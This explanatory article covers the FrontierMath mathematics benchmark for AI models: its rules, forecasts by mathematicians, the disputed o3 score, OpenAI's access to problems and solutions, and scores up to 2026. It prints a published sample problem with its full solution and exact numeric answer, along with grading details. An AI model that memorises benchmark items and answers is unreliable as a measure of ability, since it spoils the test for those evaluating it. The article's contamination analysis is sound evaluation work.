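# FrontierMath: what was forecast and what AI models scored

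## What is FrontierMath and how is it scored?

FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred original problems that tests how well AI models do advanced mathematics. Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that studies the development of AI, released it on 8 November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians worked on it, including university professors, question writers for the International Mathematical Olympiad and Fields medallists. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, commissioned 300 of the problems and has access to most of the solutions, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*.

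Epoch AI built FrontierMath because older tests had become too easy. The launch announcement, *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), reported that the top models scored above 90% on both GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH, a set of secondary-school competition problems. When every leading model scores that high, researchers call the benchmark saturated, because it has little room left to measure further progress. Mathematics is also a practical subject for a benchmark because a computer can check an answer exactly, whereas many other fields need human judges or expensive experiments.

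### The rules for a problem

Each problem had to be new and unpublished, so that its answer would not be in any model's training data. It also needed one definite answer that a script can verify, either an integer or a mathematical object such as a matrix or a symbolic expression. Someone guessing without doing the mathematics should have less than a 1% chance of being right, compared with 25% on a four-option multiple-choice question.

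Other mathematicians then reviewed each problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty, and looked for shortcuts that would let a model skip the intended work. Besiroglu and colleagues reported that a second review of a random sample found errors in about 1 problem in 20. That estimate proved much too low, and in June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected set that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

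These rules make marking easy and objective, but they exclude problems that require a proof, which is the main product of research mathematics. A model that reaches the right number through an unproved assumption gets the same credit as one that could justify every step.

### A sample problem

Epoch AI has published twelve of the problems and keeps the rest private. Its *FrontierMath problems* gives full solutions to five samples, one from each fifth of the difficulty range. The second easiest, "Orbit counting of matrix tuples", is a difficult-looking problem whose answer is a single number.

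The problem is to count the different lists of four matrices (square grids of numbers), each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, that meet three conditions. Every matrix multiplied by itself must give the identity matrix, the equivalent of the number 1. For three particular pairs, the product of the two matrices must give the identity when cubed. The matrices in every other pair must give the same product in either order. Two lists count as the same if a change of coordinates turns one into the other.

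Trying out matrices does not work, because infinitely many lists satisfy the conditions unless one counts equivalent lists as the same. The solver has to recognise the conditions as the rules for swapping neighbours in a row of five objects. A swap done twice cancels itself, and two swaps that do not overlap can be done in either order. Each list therefore describes a way for S₅, the group of all 120 rearrangements of five objects, to act on a 1,000-dimensional space. Mathematicians call this a representation.

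Standard theory does the next part of the work. Every representation of S₅ splits into basic building blocks, of which there are seven, with dimensions 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. What remains is a counting question: in how many ways can such blocks add up to 1,000, if the two kinds of 1, of 4 and of 5 count as different? For a total of 4 the count would be 7, because the two kinds of 1 combine in five ways and there are two single blocks of dimension 4. For 1,000 it is the coefficient of t¹⁰⁰⁰ in the power series

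1 / ((1 − t)² (1 − t⁴)² (1 − t⁵)² (1 − t⁶)),

which a short program can compute. The answer is 625,243,878,951.

Under the rules in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a model submits its answer as a Python function called answer() that takes no input and returns the result, in this case one integer. The function may run for at most 30 seconds. The model gets 1 point if the returned value is correct and 0 if it is wrong or missing. The prompt also asks the model to explain its reasoning, but the explanation doesn't affect the score, so a model that identified S₅ correctly and then overlooked one building block would get 0.

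The hardest of the five samples asks for the first seven decimal digits of the share of prime numbers that have a certain property. Nobody had published a value for that share, and the solution takes a long argument in number theory followed by a C++ program.

### Tiers and versions

Epoch AI sorts the problems into three tiers of difficulty. Tier 1 is roughly undergraduate level, Tier 2 graduate level and Tier 3 research level. The shares Epoch AI first announced, 25%, 50% and 25% respectively, are for a version from November 2024. The mix had changed by the time the set reached its full 300 problems in February 2025, according to a note in Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*

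| Tier | Approximate level | Share, November 2024 | Share, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Undergraduate | 25% | 20% |
| 2 | Graduate | 50% | 40% |
| 3 | Research | 25% | 40% |

The headline score is a simple average over all problems, so the change in mix can affect it even if a model's ability stays the same. For example, a model that solved 60% of Tier 1, 30% of Tier 2 and 10% of Tier 3 would score 32.5% with the first mix and 28% with the second.

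Tier 4 added 50 harder problems in mid-2025. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* now describes Tiers 1–3 as ranging from undergraduate problems to exploratory problems suited to an advanced graduate student, and calls only Tier 4 "research-level". Epoch AI now also uses the name FrontierMath for a wider programme that includes unsolved research problems.

Epoch AI normally reports scores on the private problems only. The original set had 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and 48 in Tier 4, so each Tier 4 problem was worth about two percentage points of the Tier 4 score. In the corrected set, 285 of the 295 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 41 of the 43 in Tier 4 are private.

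### The launch evaluation

Epoch AI tested six models for the launch. According to an InfoQ article reposted on downes.ca, they were OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1-preview and o1-mini; Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.5 Pro 002; Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet; and xAI's Grok 2 Beta. The models had ample time to think and could run Python code, test hypotheses and revise their approach. None solved more than 2% of the problems.

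A score of that size means a model solved a handful of problems at most. All six models scored close to zero at launch, but the results could not reliably rank them or show how far they were from the next level. Epoch AI later replaced the code used for these first runs, so its later scores come from a different set-up.

### What a score depends on

A statement such as "the model scored 25% on FrontierMath" leaves out most of what a reader needs to compare that score with another.

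Scores can vary with who runs the test. AI developers test their own models, and Epoch AI runs separate tests with its own scaffold, the software that passes the problem to the model, executes its code and collects the answer. Epoch AI measured 11% for OpenAI's o3-mini (high), but higher figures also circulated. Glazer, a co-author of the launch announcement, said on the forum LessWrong that Epoch AI did not know what explained the higher figures, and suggested heavy computing power, tools, scaffolding or majority voting over many attempts. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives another possible reason for the differences in the o3 and o3-mini results. OpenAI may have used an earlier version of the benchmark with 180 problems, whereas Epoch AI used the 290 private problems in the later version.

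The reliability of a developer's servers can affect a model's score. When Epoch AI tested Grok 4 on Tier 4 in July 2025, 8 of the 48 attempts had connection errors, and Epoch AI's procedure generally marked such attempts as wrong. The 2% score therefore probably somewhat understates the model's ability.

Models also have a token limit, which caps how long they can work on a problem. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 25% with a limit of 100,000 tokens and 29% with a limit of 1,000,000. GPT-5 had exceeded the smaller limit on only 3% of the problems, so chance may well account for part of the gain. Epoch AI raised its standard limit tenfold in November 2025 because more and more models were reaching it, and the limit is now 1,000,000 tokens per problem.

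Every model can run Python, so the scores measure mathematical ability with the help of a computer, as Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) explains. Epoch AI also considers web search legitimate, since the problems are private and mathematicians look up papers too, but its standard scaffold in 2025 did not offer it. ChatGPT Agent, the only system with web search in a large comparison that Epoch AI made in October 2025, solved 14 problems that no other system had solved. Epoch AI thought web search was the likely reason, as some FrontierMath problems depend on obscure results that the solver has to adapt.

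The number of runs can change a score more than any of this. Models do not give the same answer every time, so a model may fail a problem on Monday and solve it on Tuesday. The usual measure, pass@1, is the share of problems solved in a single run. Pass@N is the share solved at least once in N runs. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on Tiers 1–3 of the original set 32 times:

| Runs (N) | Pass@N | Problems solved at least once |
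|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 85 |
| 2 | 35% | 101 |
| 4 | 39% | 114 |
| 8 | 43% | 123 |
| 16 | 45% | 130 |
| 32 | 46% | 134 |

Each doubling added fewer problems than the one before, and Epoch AI estimated that the curve would level off below 50%. Pass@1 indicates what a user can expect from one attempt, while pass@N gives an idea of which problems a model can solve at all. On the small Tier 4 set, the two measures differed after only two runs. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems (13%) in each run, but not the same six, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives its pass@2 as eight problems (17%). Human scores also depend on how solved problems are counted. In a competition that Epoch AI held at MIT, eight human teams solved 19% of the problems on average, but at least one team solved about 35% of them.

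The problem set also changes. Besides the large correction of June 2026, Epoch AI made smaller repairs. In January 2026, it fixed faults affecting two Tier 4 problems, one in the grader and one in the problem statement, and adjusted the scores it had already published for several models.

### How a forecast is stated and judged

A numerical forecast for a benchmark consists of a score and a date. Suppose five people predict the best score on Tiers 1–3 at the end of the year, and their answers are 30%, 35%, 40%, 55% and 80%. The median is the middle value, 40%. The average is 48% because the 80% answer pulls it up, so surveys often report the median.

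One of the five also gives an 80% credible interval of 25% to 60%, meaning she sees an 80% chance that the true score will fall in that range. The best score at the end of the year is 52%, so the median forecast was 12 points too low, but her interval contains the result. One result is not enough to tell whether her intervals are the right width. Over many questions, about 80% of her intervals should contain the outcome, and if far fewer do, she is overconfident.

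In a prediction market, the same kind of judgement takes the form of a price. Suppose a contract pays $1 if the best score passes 50% by the end of the year, and it trades at 30 cents. Readers usually take this price as a 30% probability. If the score reaches 52%, the contract pays out, but that alone does not prove the traders wrong, because events with a 30% probability do happen. One common way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Here it is (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. A perfect forecast would score 0, and always answering 50% would score 0.25.

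Forecasting questions need an agreed result, so they come with resolution rules that state whose measurement counts and by what date. If the 52% came from the developer's own test and Epoch AI measured 47% for the same model, the contract would pay $1 if the rules accept developers' figures and nothing if they require Epoch AI's.

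## What did mathematicians expect at launch?

Epoch AI asked four mathematicians for their views around the time it launched FrontierMath. Terence Tao, Timothy Gowers and Richard Borcherds have each won the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics. Evan Chen coaches students for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). They discussed how hard the problems looked, what it would take to solve them, and when AI might take over mathematical research. None of them predicted a score for a particular date, either in the launch announcement or in the published interviews.

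### How hard the problems looked

The launch announcement by Besiroglu and colleagues includes impressions from Tao and Gowers, who reviewed some of the research-level problems. Gowers said the problems were not really in his area and "all looked like things I had no idea how to solve". He said they seemed to be at a different level of difficulty from IMO problems. Tao called the ones he saw "extremely challenging".

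The mathematicians were judging how hard the problems are for people. Gowers judged them against his own knowledge, and a specialist in the right field might have known where to start. Epoch AI's difficulty ratings are also based on human effort, including how much background knowledge a problem needs and how many hours an expert would spend on it, according to Second Thoughts' *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back*.

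A forecast also requires estimating how closely difficulty for an AI model follows difficulty for a person, and how fast the models are improving. The first estimate was uncertain. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post by someone who had competed in school mathematics contests, reported that to the author's knowledge o3-mini (high) could not solve any recent IMO problem, despite scoring 11% on FrontierMath. The comparison is loose, because the model may have earned its 11% mainly on the easier tiers, while Gowers had looked at the hardest. Still, a person who could solve one FrontierMath problem in nine would normally solve some Olympiad problems.

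Even experts could misjudge what AI could already do, let alone how fast it would improve. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, came close to a gold-medal standard at the IMO. Gowers described its abilities as "well beyond what I thought was state of the art", in a remark that Epoch AI quotes in the introduction to its interviews.

### What it would take to solve them

Tao also thought that solving the problems "in the near term" would basically take a real expert in the area or a semi-expert, such as a graduate student in a related field. The semi-expert might work with a modern AI and a lot of algebra software. He did not mention an AI working alone as an option. He also did not say how long the near term would last or how many problems he had in mind.

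A stronger remark is also attributed to Tao. The Obsolete Newsletter's *We are in a new paradigm of AI progress*, which a freelance journalist wrote on the day OpenAI announced o3, quotes him on the hardest problems: "I think they will resist AIs for several years at least." Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, gives a shorter version, cites Epoch AI as the source and applies it to Tier 3. In both reports, the remark is about the hardest problems rather than the whole benchmark. Both are second-hand and neither gives the occasion, so the wording is less certain than that of the "near term" remark. The launch announcement does not include the sentence, but its quotation from Tao ends in an ellipsis, so the line may come from the same comment.

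Wolf also quotes Igor Pak, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, who thought some problems would be solved within 5 or 10 years and others might take another 50. Pak did not say how many problems belonged in each group, so his remark can't be converted into a predicted score.

Other mathematicians reacted similarly. In the *Zulip Chat Archive* (2024) of discussions among users of the proof-checking software Lean, one participant called FrontierMath "less a benchmark and more a challenge". This person thought an AI with a very high score would be comparable to one that could beat the top human players at Go.

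The only percentage comes from Yang-Hui He, a mathematician who helped write Tier 4. In *Calabi-Yau at 50* (He, 2026), he recalls a feeling at the launch that the benchmark "would be safe for years" and that AI models would not exceed 5%. But he joined the project in May 2025, six months after the launch, and wrote this once scores were far above 5%. He also dates the launch to December instead of November 2024, and does not say whose feeling it was. His recollection is useful evidence of the general mood, but not a forecast recorded in advance.

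### When AI might take over research

In its interviews, Epoch AI asked the four mathematicians about AI systems that discover and prove new theorems without human oversight, which would be a much larger advance than a high benchmark score. All four considered this possible in principle, and two gave numerical estimates.

Borcherds said AI would not overtake humans at research in the next year but almost certainly would in the next 100, "so I'll go for about ten years or so". He drew a parallel with chess, where strong players had told him twenty or thirty years earlier that computers would soon stop improving because there were things about the game they would never understand. The computers kept improving. He expected people and AI to produce proofs together for a short time, after which human intervention would only make the work worse.

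Tao was more cautious and did not expect AI to do unassisted research within three to four years, because he thought mathematicians would first need a lot of experience working with it. He accepted that full automation might be possible within a decade with investment on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He had higher expectations for assisted work, and thought that within about five years a mathematician might explain a proof to an AI assistant that would help turn it into a form a computer can check.

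Neither forecast period has ended. Tao's three to four years from launch will end between November 2027 and November 2028, and Borcherds's ten years will end in about 2034.

Even a perfect FrontierMath score would not show early whether these forecasts are right, because a researcher also has to find a question worth asking and prove the result, which the AI model might still be unable to do unassisted.

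The interviewees named obstacles that affect both the benchmark and research. One was a shortage of training data. Tao said that many research areas have only about a dozen relevant papers, and Sensi SL quotes him as calling the necessary training data "almost nonexistent". Another was that AI models were bad at learning from failed attempts. Mathematicians publish their best proofs and leave out the false starts, so the training data contains few examples of people recovering from them.

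The interviewees suggested that developers could ease the shortage of training data by recording mathematicians as they correct their mistakes while working with AI, or by using proof-checking software to generate large amounts of artificial data. Epoch AI added an option that none of the four had mentioned, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training strengthens the reasoning that works. OpenAI had already used this method for its o1 model. About six weeks after FrontierMath's launch, it announced o1's successor, o3, with a score of 25.2% on the benchmark. Reinforcement learning with checkable answers has since been listed among the main reasons for the later progress. The interviewees described the obstacles facing the models of 2024 fairly, but their description could not be used to predict how long those obstacles would last.

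### What would count as a hit or a miss

The mathematicians gave no score or date, so judging their expectations depends on how the reader interprets them. Tao, for example, expected the problems to "resist AIs for several years at least". If "several" means three, the claim runs until November 2027. "Resist" could mean that AI makes no progress, that at least half of the problems stay unsolved, or that AI does not solve the great majority. The claim could cover all of Tiers 1–3 or only the research-level problems that Tao had seen. The table applies each reading of "resist" to the full set of 300 problems and to the roughly 120 in Tier 3, using the February 2025 mix of tiers.

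| Meaning of "resist" | The claim fails if the best score | Problems solved, Tiers 1–3 | Problems solved, Tier 3 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No progress | rises above 2% | 7 | 3 |
| At least half unsolved | passes 50% | 151 | 61 |
| Great majority not solved | reaches 80% | 240 | 96 |

If the claim covers all three tiers, o3's announced score contradicted it within six weeks on the strictest reading, but not on the other two. If the claim covers only Tier 3, the score does not show whether it failed even on the strictest reading. About a quarter of the problems in the November 2024 version were in Tier 1, so a model could have scored 25% by solving only those.

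The choice of problems would still matter at much higher scores. With the November 2024 mix, a model that solved everything in Tiers 1 and 2 and nothing in Tier 3 would score 75%. Most people would then say that the benchmark had not stayed difficult for long, even though the model had solved no problems of the kind Tao reviewed.

Tao's "near term" remark has the same gaps and is also hedged. He said "basically the only way", which allows for exceptions, so a single problem solved by AI alone would hardly refute him.

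The mathematicians also attached no probabilities to these remarks. A person who is 55% sure that a benchmark will last three years and a person who is 95% sure might both say that it will resist for several years. If it falls after one year, the first person's Brier score is 0.30 and the second's is 0.90. One can reasonably say that the mathematicians' remarks suggested slower progress than o3 soon showed, but one cannot calculate how wrong they were or whether they did better or worse than people who gave numbers.

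Borcherds came closest to a proper forecast. He gave a central estimate, a near limit and a far limit, but no rule for deciding when AI has overtaken humans at research.

### How the remarks reached forecasters

Journalists repeated Tao's "near term" comment within days, sometimes omitting its qualifications. Creative Collaboration's *New secret math benchmark stumps AI models and PhDs alike* (2024), a repost of an Ars Technica article, noted that Tao and Gowers had reviewed only portions of the benchmark. Best of AI's *New secret math benchmark stumps AI models and PhDs alike* (2024), a short summary of the same article, dropped the domain expert from Tao's list and presented combining a semi-expert, AI and algebra software as the only way to solve the problems. PC Gamer presented the comment as a description of the FrontierMath problems in general. Its writer added his own conclusion that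 AI was "clearly a way off" the reasoning of the best human minds.

The comment then appeared in a survey that asked for numerical forecasts. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the survey, which ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and drew 421 respondents. One question asked for the best FrontierMath score by the end of 2025. According to the background notes, Tao, Gowers, Borcherds and Chen had evaluated the problems and "unanimously characterized" them as exceptionally challenging. The notes then gave Tao's "near term" comment, again as a description of FrontierMath problems in general.

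The survey gave no human score for FrontierMath. Instead, it repeated the four mathematicians' opinion under the heading "Human Performance". For other benchmarks, this heading gave a figure that respondents could compare with AI scores. For OSWorld, a test of everyday computer use, it was 72.4%, the score computer science students had achieved. For Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, it was 100%, because at least one professional-level team had solved each task.

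The notes did not include Borcherds's figure of ten years or Tao's doubts about the next three to four years. Respondents therefore knew how difficult experts thought the problems were, but had to work out a forecast themselves. They also saw sample problems and the scores of existing models, so it is impossible to say how much the mathematicians' words influenced their answers.

### What they said afterwards

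People other than the four mathematicians were the first to say that o3 had surprised them. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, called the result "far better than our team expected so soon after release" (Pillay, 2024, *AI Models Are Getting Smarter. New Tests Are Racing to Catch Up*). Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, told The Obsolete Newsletter that he had expected such a score to take more than a year. His statement includes both a score and a timeframe, but he made it after seeing the result.

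Mathematicians more widely had a similar experience in July 2025, when several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Few had expected the models to become that good that quickly, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*. Yang-Hui He had treated language models as the least mature of three approaches in a 2024 review of AI in mathematics, which he now calls "grossly outdated". He also recalls that in 2020 the computer scientist Christian Szegedy predicted that computers would surpass humans at proving theorems by 2030. Mathematicians took the prediction as a joke at the time, but Yang-Hui He now thinks the date may have been too late.

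In 2023, Tao predicted that "2026-level AI", used properly, would be "a trustworthy co-author in mathematical research" (quoted in AI Beat's *the 2026 prediction*, 2026). In September 2024, two months before the FrontierMath launch, he compared working with an OpenAI model to advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student". *AI Is Ready for Primetime in Math and Theoretical Physics* (Nicholson, 2026) reports that by March 2026 he considered current models "ready for primetime" in both fields, but the article appeared on a website run by OpenAI, which has an interest in that verdict. Tao was more measured when he spoke to Quanta Magazine. He called 2025 the year AI "really started being useful" but described its results as scattered successes in "a big sea of unreported failures".

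Tao's view of unassisted AI research has changed less. Hvylya's *Human-AI Hybrids Will Dominate Math Far Longer Than People Think, Tao Says* reports his view that people working with AI will dominate mathematics "for a lot longer", because AI still lacks some of the necessary ingredients. In 2024, he similarly wanted to see much more joint work before any full automation.

Gowers also continues to distinguish a correct answer from good mathematics. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, reports that in recent public comments he stresses the insight and explanation that make a solution intelligible. The survey also notes that finished proofs commonly omit the steps that led to them. FrontierMath gives no credit for insight, explanation or those steps.

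In the summer of 2026, Tao asked the International Congress of Mathematicians to assume that AI would soon perform "a reasonable fraction of mathematical tasks", according to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026). He offered this as a premise for discussing what mathematicians value, not as a prediction. His accompanying essay, *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), cites a test with ten unpublished research-level problems. For seven of them, at least one AI system produced an acceptable solution, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

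According to *From Solvers to Research*, Tao now states claims about future AI more precisely, specifying the task, the field of mathematics, the tools, the cost, the amount of human supervision and the standard for success. His 2024 "near term" comment specified the tools and the human help, but not the standard for success or the length of time.

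## How did scores on Tiers 1–3 rise from o3 onwards?

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, 42 days after FrontierMath's launch, and claimed that the model had solved 25.2% of the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The released version scored only about 10% when Epoch AI tested it the following April. The best score in Epoch AI's own tests reached 29% by October 2025, 40.7% at the end of that year and 50% in early 2026. On the corrected set of June 2026, the best score was 87%.

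### What lay behind OpenAI's 25%

OpenAI presented o3 before the public could use the model. OpenAI ran the FrontierMath test itself, using its own copy of the problems.

The amount of computing power and number of attempts OpenAI used are uncertain. Epoch AI took no part in the run, so it could only suggest that OpenAI may have had a more powerful scaffold or used more computing power per problem. OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese acknowledged at the time that o3 was more expensive to run than any earlier model.

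Another test of o3, announced the same day, shows that OpenAI was willing to use far more tokens on a question than Epoch AI's standard test allowed. ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs a benchmark of visual puzzles, tested the model at two settings that OpenAI had chosen. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), o3 made 6 attempts at each puzzle in the smaller setting and 1,024 in the larger one, which took 172 times as much computing power. The smaller setting used 33.5 million tokens on 100 puzzles, or 335,000 per puzzle. If token use rose in proportion to computing power, the larger one used almost 58 million per puzzle. Epoch AI's standard limit for a FrontierMath problem was 100,000 tokens until November 2025. OpenAI may not have used either setting for FrontierMath.

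Many attempts can help even if the model may submit only one answer. Suppose a model finds the right number in 30% of its attempts and makes a different mistake each time it fails. In 100 attempts, the right number turns up about 30 times and each wrong number once. Submitting the most common answer earns the point on a problem that the model usually gets wrong. Voting like this suits FrontierMath because the answers are often very large numbers, and unrelated mistakes rarely produce the same one, but it fails when the model keeps making the same mistake.

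A single run on the 180-problem version that OpenAI may have used can't produce a score of 25.2%, because 45 correct answers make 25.0% and 46 make 25.6%. OpenAI presumably averaged several runs or used a different number of problems.

### What Epoch AI measured

Epoch AI published its results for the released o3 on 18 April 2025. The model scored about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 15–19%, and o3-mini came second, ahead of o3. Epoch AI later gave 18.7% as its highest score for o3, so its results for the model also varied considerably.

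Part of the difference from OpenAI's figure probably arose because OpenAI had tested a pre-release version of o3 in December. ARC Prize also found the released o3 significantly weaker than the December version on its puzzles, possibly because of changes in architecture and training data, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*.

The problems had also changed. Epoch AI's April test used 290 problems, and the share of research-level (Tier 3) problems in the benchmark had grown from 25% to 40%. If OpenAI's version had the November 2024 mix and o3 kept the same success rate within each tier, the change of mix alone could have lowered its score from 25.2% to 20.2% at worst. The shares of Tier 1 and Tier 2 both shrank to four-fifths of their earlier size, so the score would have fallen that far only if o3 had solved no Tier 3 problems.

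The mix of problems can account for at most a third of the drop from 25.2% to 10%, but it could explain most of the gap between 25.2% and 18.7%. The new problems may also have been harder than the old ones in the same tier. Chance can move scores on sets of this size by several points, but it is very unlikely to move them by fifteen.

The rest of the gap must come from the model and from how each organisation ran the test. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* notes that OpenAI reported 32% for o3-mini with its own scaffold and Python, compared with Epoch AI's 11%, which suggests that how the test is run can make a large difference.

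OpenAI's 25.2% is best understood as the score of an unreleased version of o3 with a generous set-up. Epoch AI's 10% is closer to what an ordinary user could expect from the released model in one attempt. Both figures may be correct, but a forecaster who started from 25% for 2025 was using a score that Epoch AI could not reproduce with the released o3.

### What OpenAI owned and who knew

When OpenAI announced the score, few people knew that it had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the partnership. Epoch AI says it asked before the launch in November but received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. On 20 December, it added a sentence to the fifth version of its FrontierMath paper thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". The sentence did not mention ownership or access to the problems.

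The arrangement became widely known in January 2025 through *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a LessWrong post by an Epoch AI contractor. The post reported that many mathematicians who had written problems did not know about OpenAI's role. Epoch AI had asked them to sign confidentiality agreements and not to discuss the problems by email or write them in online editors. The contractor believed most of the mathematicians expected the questions and answers to stay entirely private and only Epoch AI to run the test.

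Epoch AI then set out the terms of its arrangement with OpenAI. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and had access to all the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a planned holdout set of 50. Epoch AI could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share questions or answers with anyone else. OpenAI had also commissioned a set of harder problems. Nat Friedman, a technology investor, had funded an earlier pilot of the benchmark.

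Tamay Besiroglu, then associate director of Epoch AI, apologised in the comments under the LessWrong post. He wrote that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to be open and that "our mathematicians deserved to know who might have access to their work". The contract had prevented Epoch AI from naming OpenAI, but Epoch AI acknowledged in its clarification that it could have told all the contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. It had told some of them, but not systematically.

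Epoch AI's statements about the holdout set also contradicted each other. Besiroglu's comment described the set as a safeguard that already allowed independent testing. Around the same time, Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said that Epoch AI was still developing it, and Epoch AI wrote in its clarification that it was "finalizing" the set. So nobody could have used the set to check the 25.2% when OpenAI announced that score.

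### Could access have raised the score?

Knowing the problems could help a developer in several ways, most obviously by letting it train a model on the solutions, so that the model remembers answers instead of working them out. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed not to do this, but only verbally. Several commenters urged Epoch AI to get the promise in writing. One mathematician who had contributed problems replied that a written promise would not reassure them much, because outsiders could hardly check it and developers sometimes train on test data without noticing.

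*‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) covered the dispute on 21 January. OpenAI had not answered a question about training by then. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about human-level AI, told Meyer's colleague that OpenAI had staged the o3 presentation to look closer to human-level AI than it was. He wanted OpenAI to explain what it had trained on, directly or indirectly, and whether it had produced extra training data from the problems.

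McAleese denied that OpenAI had used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. He said the company had downloaded the problems long after it fixed the training data, and had looked at o3's results only after choosing which version of the model to announce.

That detail matters because a developer can gain an advantage without training on the problems. *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, another LessWrong discussion, raises the possibility that OpenAI used the benchmark to check a process reward model, which is a second model that grades the steps in a chain of reasoning. A developer could try several such graders and keep the one that led to the highest FrontierMath score.

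Choosing a version by its score can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose a developer tests 20 equally good versions that would each average 20%, and chance typically moves a score by two points. The highest score will usually be around 24%, so if the developer announces only that one, about four of its points are luck. McAleese's account, if accurate, rules out this kind of selection for o3.

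Glazer thought the score was legitimate. He said OpenAI had no incentive to lie about its internal results, but that Epoch AI could not vouch for the score until it had run its own evaluation. The timing supports him to some extent. One commenter pointed out that work on the problems had started only around September 2024, which left little time for the problems to influence a model OpenAI announced in December.

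Some critics worried more about the effect on AI development than about the score. They argued that contributors had wanted to help the public notice dangerous capabilities, but that OpenAI could now test many small experimental models on the problems and learn which changes worked. A sceptic asked why this mattered when OpenAI already had plenty of hard problems for training. The reply was that good, difficult tests are much scarcer than training material, and that frequent testing is far more useful to a developer than a single final score. Another commenter expected that the public benefit of knowing how fast AI was improving would outweigh any harm from faster AI development.

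### What the holdout problems revealed

More than a year after the o3 claim, Epoch AI tested GPT-5.4 Pro and compared its results on held-out problems with its results on the others. By then, OpenAI had the statements of all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. OpenAI had not seen the solutions to the other 53.

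| Problems in Tiers 1–3 | Number | Share solved by GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had the solutions | 237 | 52% |
| Epoch AI held the solutions back | 53 | 42% |

Besiroglu and colleagues explain in their conflict-of-interest statement that Epoch AI had planned to choose the held-out solutions at random. A random choice should make the two groups about equally difficult on average, so a large gap in scores would suggest that access had helped.

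Epoch AI says the ten-point gap is not statistically significant. The percentages correspond to roughly 123 and 22 solved problems. If access made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would still occur by chance about one time in six. On Tier 4, the gap was in the opposite direction.

But the comparison is too small to show whether there was an advantage. With only 53 held-out problems, the gap would have to be about 15 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 4 points in favour of the held-out problems to about 25 points in favour of the others, so the result is compatible with no advantage or a considerable one.

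The test also covers only access to the solutions. OpenAI had the statements of the held-out problems too, so it could in principle have paid mathematicians to solve them. GPT-5.4 Pro's results are also not direct evidence of how o3 reached 25.2%.

OpenAI has exclusive access to its part of the benchmark, according to Our World in Data, but its competitors' models have also scored well. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think scored about as well as GPT-5 in October 2025, and an Anthropic model had the highest score in June 2026. These results make it unlikely that leaked answers caused the overall rise in scores, although they do not rule out a smaller advantage for OpenAI's models.

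### The best scores up to 2026

The table lists the main steps in the published scores. It includes the April 2025 results because they were Epoch AI's first check on o3, even though they were lower than the score OpenAI had claimed.

| Date | Model | Score, Tiers 1–3 | Evaluator | Problem set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Best of six models | Under 2% | Epoch AI | Original, launch version |
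| 20 December 2024 | o3, pre-release | 25.2% | OpenAI | Original, possibly 180 problems |
| 18 April 2025 | o3, released version | About 10% | Epoch AI | Original, 290 problems |
| 18 April 2025 | o4-mini | 15–19% | Epoch AI | Original, 290 problems |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 | 29% | Epoch AI | Original, 290 problems |
| October 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | About 29% | Epoch AI | Original, 290 problems |
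| End of 2025 | Best model of the year | 40.7% | Epoch AI | Original, 290 problems |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 50% | Epoch AI | Original, 290 problems |
| 12 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 87% | Epoch AI | Corrected, 285 problems |

The rows from April 2025 to early 2026 are the easiest to compare because Epoch AI used the same 290 problems throughout. Over that period, the best score rose from roughly 50 solved problems to about 145. The comparison is imperfect because Epoch AI raised its standard token limit in November 2025. However, GPT-5 had already been given the higher limit when it scored 29%, so the change does not explain the gains after October.

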